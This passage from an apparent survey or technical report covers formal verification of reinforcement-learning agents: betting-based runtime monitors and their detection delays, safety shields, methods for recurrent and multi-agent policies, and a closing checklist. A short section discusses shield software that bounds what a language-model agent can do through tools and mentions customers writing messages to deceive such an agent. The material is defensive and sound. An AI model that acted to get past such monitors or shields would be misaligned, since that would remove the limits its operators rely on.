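The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. After the step, it subtracts the allowed change in the certificate from the actual change, then divides this difference by a bound on how far it can fall below zero. The resulting score W is therefore never below −1. The monitor then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.

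If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set to go off when the wealth reaches 20 then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs.

For the faulty halving agent, a monitor could use the certificate |x|³ and test only that its value does not rise on average. A normal step reduces the value to an eighth, so the score is −7/8. A fault multiplies it by eight, so the score is +7. These scores ignore the minimum that the paper sets for the divisor, which matters when x is extremely close to 0. With a stake of 0.1, a normal step multiplies the monitor's wealth by 0.9125 and a fault multiplies it by 1.7.

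At the assumed fault probability of 0.1, the monitor's expected wealth falls by about 0.9% per step. If the true probability is 0.3, its wealth grows by about 10% per step in the long run and typically reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 30 steps. But five faults in a row move the agent from 0.1 to 3.2, which is unsafe, and raise the monitor's wealth to only 14.2, so the alarm would come one fault too late.

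In the paper's experiments, the best monitor gave more weight to past scores from states near the current one. This weighting helps when a certificate fails in only part of the state space. Across 18 settings of three control systems with altered dynamics, that monitor raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for a monitor that weighted all past scores equally. For learned neural controllers and certificates, the rates were 43% and 11%.

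Monitors can take a long time to detect violations and can easily miss weak ones. When a building's heating lost 8% of its power, the best monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, but half of the alarms came after more than 3,000 observations. In another system, weakening the controller by 5% violated the certificate at every step, yet each monitor detected the violation in fewer than half of the runs.

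An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but the agent may not be in danger. Someone still has to decide how to respond, for example by stopping the agent or switching to a backup. The paper leaves shields and repairs triggered by its alarms to future work.

### The costs of a safety layer

A safety layer can be so cautious that the agent achieves nothing. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever. The safety layer would be working correctly, because safety rules alone do not require the car to reach its destination. Developers therefore need to measure task performance with the safety layer switched on.

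Safety also requires a safe action in every state that the agent can reach. In traffic this may be impossible, since another driver can cause a collision that the agent cannot avoid. Developers often adopt a weaker specification that does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. Anyone who calls a car "provably safe" under this specification should state that it excludes these collisions.

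The calculation has to finish before the next action is due. A ready-made backup controller only has to supply one safe action, while masking discrete actions requires checking all of them. Projection may require solving an optimization problem at every step, and numerical errors sometimes make it appear unsolvable. Krasowski and colleagues needed a fallback for such cases, so they generally advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists.

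Larger systems remain difficult. The benchmark's pendulum has only two state variables and its quadrotor six, and converting the safe set into the form the checks require takes too much computation for systems with many more. The survey includes a few cases that are more realistic, such as a physical model race car protected by a method from Kochdumper and colleagues, but few applications to high-dimensional nonlinear systems.

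An inaccurate model can also lead the shield to approve an unsafe action. If wheel slip can move the agent 0.1 further than the model predicts, the projected action of +0.2 can take it from 0.8 to 1.1, outside the safe set. A larger disturbance bound would prevent this but make the shield block more of the network's actions.

The shield also needs an accurate measurement of the state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state to within a known error, so their results don't cover cases such as a parked van blocking a car's view of a pedestrian. Even a small sensor error changes which actions are safe. If the safe set ends at 1.0 and a sensor reading of 0.8 can be wrong by up to 0.1, the true state may be 0.9, and the largest safe action is +0.1 instead of +0.2. If the error can actually reach 0.2, the agent may already be at 1.0, and the approved action of +0.1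 would take it outside the safe set.

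## Choosing a method for a given agent and environment

The choice of verification method depends on what one needs to prove and how much one knows about the environment. The six questions introduced earlier for describing a method can also guide this choice, if one starts with those that rule out the most methods.

### A decision procedure

1. Write down the property and the time it must cover. If it concerns single decisions of a policy without memory, use a step-wise verifier. The remaining steps are for properties of whole trajectories.
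2. List what is available to describe the environment. Equations or a finite model allow proofs, and a learned model does too if someone can bound its error. With only a simulator or the real system, go to step 5.
3. Ask whether the model allows a run of bad luck that always ends in failure. If it does, as for the faulty halving agent, calculate a bound on the probability of failure. Otherwise try a worst-case proof.
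4. Match the proof to the time span. Use reachability analysis for a fixed number of decisions, and induction or a certificate function for unlimited time. Search for counterexamples at the same time.
5. Without a usable model, fix the policy and sample runs to get a statistical bound.
6. If the result is too weak, change the system. Extract a simpler policy, retrain the network or add a shield, then start again from step 1 with the changed system.
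7. Decide what will trigger a new check, such as retraining or a change in the environment.

To prove that the halving agent keeps |x| below 2 forever, we would go to step 4 and use a barrier function such as x² − 1. If we could only run the agent, we would go to step 5 instead and could not prove the claim.

For step 1, Marzari and colleagues recommend exact solvers for finding counterexamples and over-approximation for covering a region around a state. They prefer linear relaxation or probabilistic methods for checking many states, and enumeration for finding where a policy fails.

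### What each class of method covers

The table gives the largest case found for each combination, where there is one. "If" introduces an assumption. "Not shown" means that none of the works discussed in this report demonstrates it, though other work may exist. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checked the largest networks with memory and the largest teams. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extracted controllers for the largest finite models.

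| Agent or environment | Step-wise check | Worst-case closed-loop proof | Probability bound from a model | Sampled runs | Smoothing against attacks | Extraction or shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions | Covered: ACAS Xu, 300 units | Covered: vertical collision avoidance, unlimited time | Covered: two hidden layers of up to 64 units | Covered: Racetrack, almost 150 million states | Covered: Freeway, 200 steps | Covered: six-variable quadrotor |
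| Continuous actions | Covered: Aurora, 48 units | Covered: 12-variable quadrotor, 50 decisions | If policy and environment are Lipschitz continuous: three nonlinear tasks | Covered: quadrotor | If the claim concerns reward, not single actions: mountain car | Covered: six-variable quadrotor |
| Random policy | If the claim is a range for each action's probability: layers of up to 64 units | Not shown | Covered: cruise control, 7 steps | Covered: Freeway, 10,000 episodes | Covered: Freeway | If the environment is a finite model: 520,000 states |
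| Memory | If someone supplies the possible memory states | If the environment is piecewise linear: two 32-unit layers, 10 steps | Not shown for the network itself | Covered: 520,000 states | Not shown | If the environment is a finite model: 520,000 states |
| Camera input | If the claim concerns pixel changes or generated images: taxiing aircraft | Not shown | Not shown | If simulated images match real ones: Freeway | If the claim concerns pixel changes: Freeway | Not shown |
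| Several agents | Not shown for the team | If the environment is piecewise linear: four agents, 9 steps | Not shown | If the other agents behave as in the runs | Not shown | Not shown |
| Known dynamics | Covered, but the check ignores them | Covered: 12-variable quadrotor | If the probabilities are known too: 16,899 abstract states | Covered: Racetrack | Covered: Freeway | Covered: six-variable quadrotor |
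| Learned dynamics | Covered, but the check ignores them | If a bound on the model's error holds | If the learned probability ranges hold | If real runs correct the model's error | Covered for single actions | If the model includes every real transition |
| Unknown dynamics | Covered for single decisions | Not shown | If the goal is only to arrive with probability 1 | Covered, for conditions like those in the runs | If one can run the agent many times: Freeway | Not shown |

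An agent usually belongs in several rows, and a method has to cover all of them at once. For example, closed-loop proofs cover quadrotors with continuous actions and known dynamics, but not quadrotors that steer by camera. Even when two rows are marked "covered", the results may come from different tools that nobody has combined. The cruise control case for random policies comes from Bacci and Parker, whose method assumes that the policy has no memory.

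### Policies with memory

A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers called the hidden state. A verifier's counterexample may rely on a hidden state that could never occur.

A version of the running example remembers its previous position h, with h = 0 at the start, and chooses a = −x + 0.25h. Starting at 1, it moves to 0, then 0.25, 0 and 0.0625. We want to show that the action is never positive when x is between 0.2 and 1. A step-wise verifier that allows any h between −1 and 1 finds a counterexample at x = 0.2 and h = 1, where the action is +0.05. But this combination never occurs, because at every step either the position or the memory is 0.

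Marzari and colleagues exclude such cases by counting a violation only if some feasible hidden state, one that a real history could produce, leads to an unsafe action on the current observation. In the example, a memory of 1 and a position of 0.2 are each feasible but cannot occur together, so the history must be one that leads to the current observation. Determining which histories do requires a model of the environment, so even a claim about a single decision by a policy with memory depends on the closed loop.

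*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) handles memory by unrolling the network. After n observations, a recurrent network gives the same output as an ordinary network with n copies of the recurrent layer. The paper's tool, RNSVerify, encodes these copies and a piecewise-linear model of the environment as a mixed-integer program. RNSVerify is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps in that model.

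The way the copies receive their observations greatly affects verification time. One version of RNSVerify applies the input weights to all observations at the start and carries the results forward. The other carries the raw observations and applies the weights only when the network needs them. In the test problem, a pendulum, a raw observation has two numbers and a processed one has 16, so the second version needs 4,970 variables for eight steps instead of 11,130. It solved each eight-step query in about 0.7 seconds, while the first took between 4 and 12 minutes. The second version was slightly slower in a few short runs in the original results, although Mazouni and colleagues describe it as faster in every case.

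In one counterexample, the agent pushes an upright pendulum the same way three times, and the pendulum ends up 0.046 radians to the left, just over the limit of π/70 (about 0.045). The environment model was a ReLU network that approximates the pendulum, so a model error of little more than 0.001 radians could reverse the result. It would be sensible to replay this counterexample in the original simulator.

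Unrolling scales poorly because each action depends on every observation so far, so eight steps take 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio encode the recurrence directly instead. On a simulated lunar lander with two 32-unit recurrent layers, RNSVerify took over two hours for five steps and timed out at six. The direct encoding took about 80 seconds for five steps and up to 37 minutes for ten. Hosseini and colleagues cut the ten-step time to less than ten minutes by first calculating rough bounds, which determine whether many of the ReLU units are active or inactive before the exact solver starts.

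They can also prove that some properties hold forever. One of their methods starts with the possible initial states and memories, adds whatever can follow, and stops when a step adds nothing new. For the example agent, the first set has x between −1 and 1 and h = 0. The second has x = 0 and h between −1 and 1. The third has x between −0.25 and 0.25 and h = 0, so it lies inside the first. The first two sets together are therefore an invariant, which doesn't contain the false counterexample. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) instead uses invariants that limit each memory unit to a value that grows in proportion to time.

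On cart-pole, Hosseini and colleagues took under 12 seconds per query to prove that a policy with two 16-unit layers keeps the pole balanced forever. For a policy with one 32-unit layer, they proved the strictest limit on the angle, π/40, in 41 seconds, but the queries for two looser limits timed out. A policy that meets the strictest limit also meets the looser ones, so the timeouts are not evidence against it. The printed formula limits the angle on one side only, possibly because of a misprint, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it. The proofs also rely on piecewise-linear approximations of the equations of motion.

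If the environment has a finite model, an alternative is to extract a finite-state controller from the network and verify the controller. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) add a layer that rounds the hidden state to a short list of values, each −1, 0 or 1. A list of three values has at most 27 combinations, which become the controller's nodes. They run the network to find the transitions between nodes, then combine the controller with the environment model and use a model checker to calculate the controller's probability of success.

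If that probability is too low, the next step is to measure how random the controller's choices are in the states that matter most. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training, whereas firm but wrong choices suggest that the controller needs more memory. One passage in the paper reverses this rule, but the paper's formula and example support the version given here.

The largest model had 160,000 states, and a controller with nine nodes reached its target safely with probability 98%. On two of the smaller tasks, the costs in Carr and colleagues' table are 9% and 10% above those of a near-optimal solver, although they describe their results as within 2% of the optimum. Marzari and colleagues list this method as step-wise, although it analyzes whole trajectories.

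Hudák and colleagues train a network by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, then extract controllers whose number of nodes can be fixed in advance. On a model with 520,000 states, the network had a 61% chance of success, as estimated by simulation. The extracted controllers, with only three nodes, had a verified chance of 58%, compared with 40% for a controller from a leading conventional solver. The solver was clearly better on one of the smaller models.

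Their method can also find the worst result over a set of up to 12,000 possible models. Extraction loses more performance here. In one case, the same kind of network performed as well as the original once the researchers removed its memory limit, so the small number of nodes caused the loss.

As with VIPER's trees, the certificate covers the extracted controller, not the network. Extraction is the better choice for long tasks in a finite model if developers can deploy the controller. Developers who have to deploy the network can currently verify it only for short runs and a few simple tasks of unlimited length.

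### Several agents

For a cooperating team, Marzari and colleagues say a violation occurs when at least one agent, judged on its own observation and memory, breaks the required property. They conclude that the worst agent determines the team's safety, and that one can check the agents separately without adding conservatism.

Checking each agent separately can miss failures that occur when agents act together. For example, two vehicles approach a crossing, one from the west and one from the south, and each is one step away. Each follows the rule that it must not enter while another vehicle is in the crossing. Both see that the crossing is empty, enter at the same time, and collide. Separate checks find no violation because neither vehicle broke its rule.

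Checking each agent separately can also raise a false alarm, because a collision depends on both vehicles' positions and no check of one agent's action can capture that. Suppose the rule instead forbids entering while another vehicle is one step away. If the vehicle from the west always breaks this rule but the one from the south always obeys it, they never collide, but this still counts as a violation under the definition.

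Separate checks are enough if someone first proves that the local rules together prevent collisions. For example, each vehicle could give way to any vehicle on its right, so the vehicle from the west would wait for the one from the south. But if vehicles arrive from all four directions at once, each waits forever for the one on its right, so the rule prevents collisions without guaranteeing that anyone gets across. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks guarantee team safety.

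The alternative is to verify all the agents together. Hosseini and colleagues did this for teams of two and four agents, each with two 8-unit recurrent layers, over at most nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there or keeps returning, so the results do not show that the agents avoid collisions.

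### Camera input

Certificates for image input usually cover small changes to pixel values, but developers care about the scene. For example, they might want a robot to stop whenever a pedestrian is within 2 m. If the pedestrian puts on a dark coat that changes 2,500 pixels by 0.8 each, the change has a Euclidean length of 40, 25 times the radius of 1.6 that CROP certified for an agent on Freeway. A certificate with that radius would not cover the pedestrian in the coat, although it would cover many speckled images that no camera would produce.

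The image generators described earlier let users state the property in terms of the scene. If one of the generator's inputs is the distance to the pedestrian, the specification can refer to that distance directly. A closed-loop proof could in principle combine the generator and policy with equations for the robot's motion.

The proof then assumes that, for every distance, the generator can produce every image the real camera might take. A verifier can't check this assumption. For example, a generator trained on dry floors may be unable to produce the glare from a wet one. Comparing generated images with new photographs can reveal some of the missing images but can't show that none remain.

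If the system first estimates its position from the image, it is simpler to treat the camera and the estimation step together as a sensor with limited error. The halving agent stays within its safe range as long as its observation is never off by more than 2, so it is enough to bound the estimate's error by 2, for example from sampled runs.

### Transformers and language-model agents

A transformer is a network that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all parts of its input at once. Marzari and colleagues call transformer policies an open problem because attention doesn't fit the piecewise-linear methods used for ReLU networks, and because the input is a history that can vary in length. Their table has one entry for transformers, a sound but incomplete check of robustness for single decisions, which they mark as not ready for use on trained policies.

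Interval propagation can overestimate the range of attention's output because it ignores the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. For example, suppose attention takes a weighted average of two values, both equal to 1, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is exactly 1, but interval propagation gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Better relaxations reduce the error, but attention also multiplies the weights by values that depend on the same input, so errors can build up over many layers.

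A language-model agent writes text and sends some of it as commands to tools, such as a browser or a payment system. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, but none of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' table covers a whole agent of this kind. Hudák and colleagues list language models among the uses of deep reinforcement learning for which soft guarantees are enough, but such guarantees are hard to accept for an agent that can spend money.

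The size of the network is not the only difficulty. Reachability analysis needs a rule for what can happen after each action, and nobody has such a rule for websites or the people who answer an agent's emails. The set of starting conditions is also huge, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10^500 possible messages that are 100 words or fragments long. There is also no agreed way to write a requirement such as "never mislead the customer" as a formula. A proof about how the network responds to small changes in one message would not solve any of these problems.

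The property one can prove belongs to the software between the agent and its tools. If that software blocks every command that writes outside one folder, the agent can't write elsewhere through it, whatever text the model produces. Such software is a shield, and it needs a model of only the part of the environment it controls.

### Four worked choices

**An aircraft advisory network.** ACAS Xu networks are small enough for step-wise verification of each rule, ideally with two different verifiers. Proving that aircraft stay apart also requires equations of motion and an assumption about the other aircraft. VerSAILLE is a good choice if a proven control envelope already exists, because the result then covers unlimited time. The previous advisory acts as a memory, but it has only a few possible values, so the verifier can include it in the state.

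If both aircraft use the system, the envelope has to cover their joint behavior. Developers should also state which pilot responses the claim allows. Those who need regulatory approval should ask the aviation authority which evidence it accepts before choosing a method.

Suppose a quadrotor with known dynamics has to fly to a point within five seconds and hover there. Reachability analysis can verify the flight, as it did for the 12-variable quadrotor in ARCH-COMP, and a Lyapunov function can verify the hovering. If every state the quadrotor might be in after five seconds lies inside the region that the Lyapunov function certifies, the two proofs together cover unlimited time.

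The published quadrotor certificates have at most eight variables and apply to controllers trained to satisfy a certificate. A developer with an ordinary 12-variable policy may therefore have to limit the claim to five seconds or switch to a simpler hover controller that has its own certificate. Either way, the model should include the strongest wind the quadrotor will encounter.

For a camera-driven robot with only a simulator, sampled runs are the main option. The developer should first search for failures, then fix the policy and draw new runs across many buildings. Some real-world runs are also needed to measure how much the simulator differs from reality.

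A separate distance sensor can provide a stronger guarantee against collisions. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, and measures distance with an error of up to 0.05 m. It travels 0.1 m during the delay and 0.25 m while braking, so with the sensor error included, it must trigger a stop at a measured distance of 0.4 m from a fixed obstacle. Stopping takes 0.6 seconds, so for a pedestrian who may approach at 1.5 m/s, the distance rises to 1.3 m. The robot then stops before any contact, whatever the camera policy does, as long as these limits hold and the sensor detects every obstacle.

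Suppose a language-model agent issues refunds through a payment tool. If the tool refuses any refund above $100 and any refund after the tenth in a day, one can prove that the agent pays out at most $1,000 a day. If several copies of the agent run at once, they must share one counter, because ten copies with separate counters could pay out $10,000 a day. The proof does not show that the refunds go to the right customers.

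To bound an agent's error rate, one can sample requests and have people check the results. Even a 0.1% bound allows 100 errors in 100,000 requests, and it doesn't apply to customers who write messages to deceive the agent. Requiring human approval for actions that nobody can undo is therefore safer.

### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Is the certified policy the one in use, with the same weights, software and safeguards?
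2. Does the formula match the requirement in words? Check for limits on one side only, and for confusion between allowed and forbidden outputs.
3. Does the claim cover every possible starting state, and last as long as the agent will run?
4. Who compared the environment model with the real system, and in which states?
5. Is each percentage a probability of failure, a confidence level or a violation rate?
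6. If the evidence comes from runs, did the developer fix the policy and the number of runs in advance? How many earlier attempts failed?
7. If the policy has memory, which hidden states did the verifier allow?
8. If there are several agents, did anyone verify them together or prove that their separate rules are enough?
9. If the input is an image, does the property concern pixels, generated images or the real scene?
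10. How many queries ended in a timeout or "unknown", and does the claim leave them out?
11. Did a second verifier confirm the proof, or did someone replay the counterexample in the deployed software?
12. Which changes to the agent or its environment would make the claim invalid, and who checks for them?
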